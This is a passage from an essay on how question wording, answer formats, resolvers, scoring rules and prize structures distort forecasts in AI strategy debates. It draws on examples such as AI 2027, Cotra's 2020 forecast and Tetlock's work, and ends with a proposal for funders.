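Small changes in a question's wording can make a mildly trusting forecaster look pessimistic. If the six companies decide independently, the critic's 30% chance that all of them will comply is consistent with an 82% chance for each (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). A critic who believes that should also give about a 70% chance that at least five will comply. The companies probably watch one another, so the true difference between the two forecasts may be smaller, but asking about "all six" still makes the critic seem more pessimistic.

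Even the answer format can change people's estimates. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, members of the public put extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised its staff. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller.

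Question writers also choose who judges the outcome. The tournament's AGI question leaves that to Bostrom, a philosopher with well-known views on AI. This avoids arguments over the definition of AGI, but forecasters must then predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology.

Scoring can draw attention away from what can't be scored. Almost half of *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions concerned computing power, although its authors think other things matter more. Its claims about whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended received no numerical grade. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that until someone finds a way to measure alignment, "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". An adviser paid according to a public score would do better to forecast model releases than to study whether a company's safety tests miss anything.

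An example from the same LessWrong discussion shows how scoring a plan piece by piece can mislead. Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, the subject of one of the winning critiques in the effective altruism contest, was close on the growth in spending and in computing power per dollar. But it assumed that better algorithms would add about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Most parts of the forecast would have scored well, even though that one error made the overall estimate wrong.

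*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, Karger and Pavel Atanasov, 2022) accepts that ordinary tournaments are "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. It proposes also scoring people on how well they predict their peers' opinion of a question or an explanation. That would reward people for asking good questions, which a Brier score never does. It would also bring back the problem of reciprocal scoring, because whoever asked a question that peers undervalue would get no credit for it.

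Prizes for the top few forecasters bring back the incentive to gamble that drove the economic forecasters who depended on publicity. In the experiment on reciprocal scoring, over 400 people in each group competed for five prizes, so a sensible forecast close to everyone else's had little chance of winning. Paying everybody a little according to their score would remove this incentive. Even when forecasts are certain to be checked, forecasters may still be dishonest if the audience uses the results to judge their talent instead of applying a fixed rule.

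Scoring changes incentives only if the score has consequences. American intelligence agencies ran internal forecasting systems after Tetlock's work, and outside researchers found that the forecasts were accurate but that analysts made little use of them in their reports. Karger told 80,000 Hours that analysts had little reason to take part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and a good one might be forgotten. Officials also wanted explanations and were reluctant to act on a number alone. Critics and planners in AI strategy face the same incentives, and they can also keep their readers and funders without ever giving a number.

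A funder could change these incentives by requiring every applicant who defends or attacks a plan to submit five dated forecasts, and by publishing the results however they turn out. To keep the funder from choosing questions that suit its own views, defenders could write half the questions and critics the other half, and everyone would answer all of them. Each side would then have to assign probabilities to the events its opponents consider most telling, including those it would rather not discuss.
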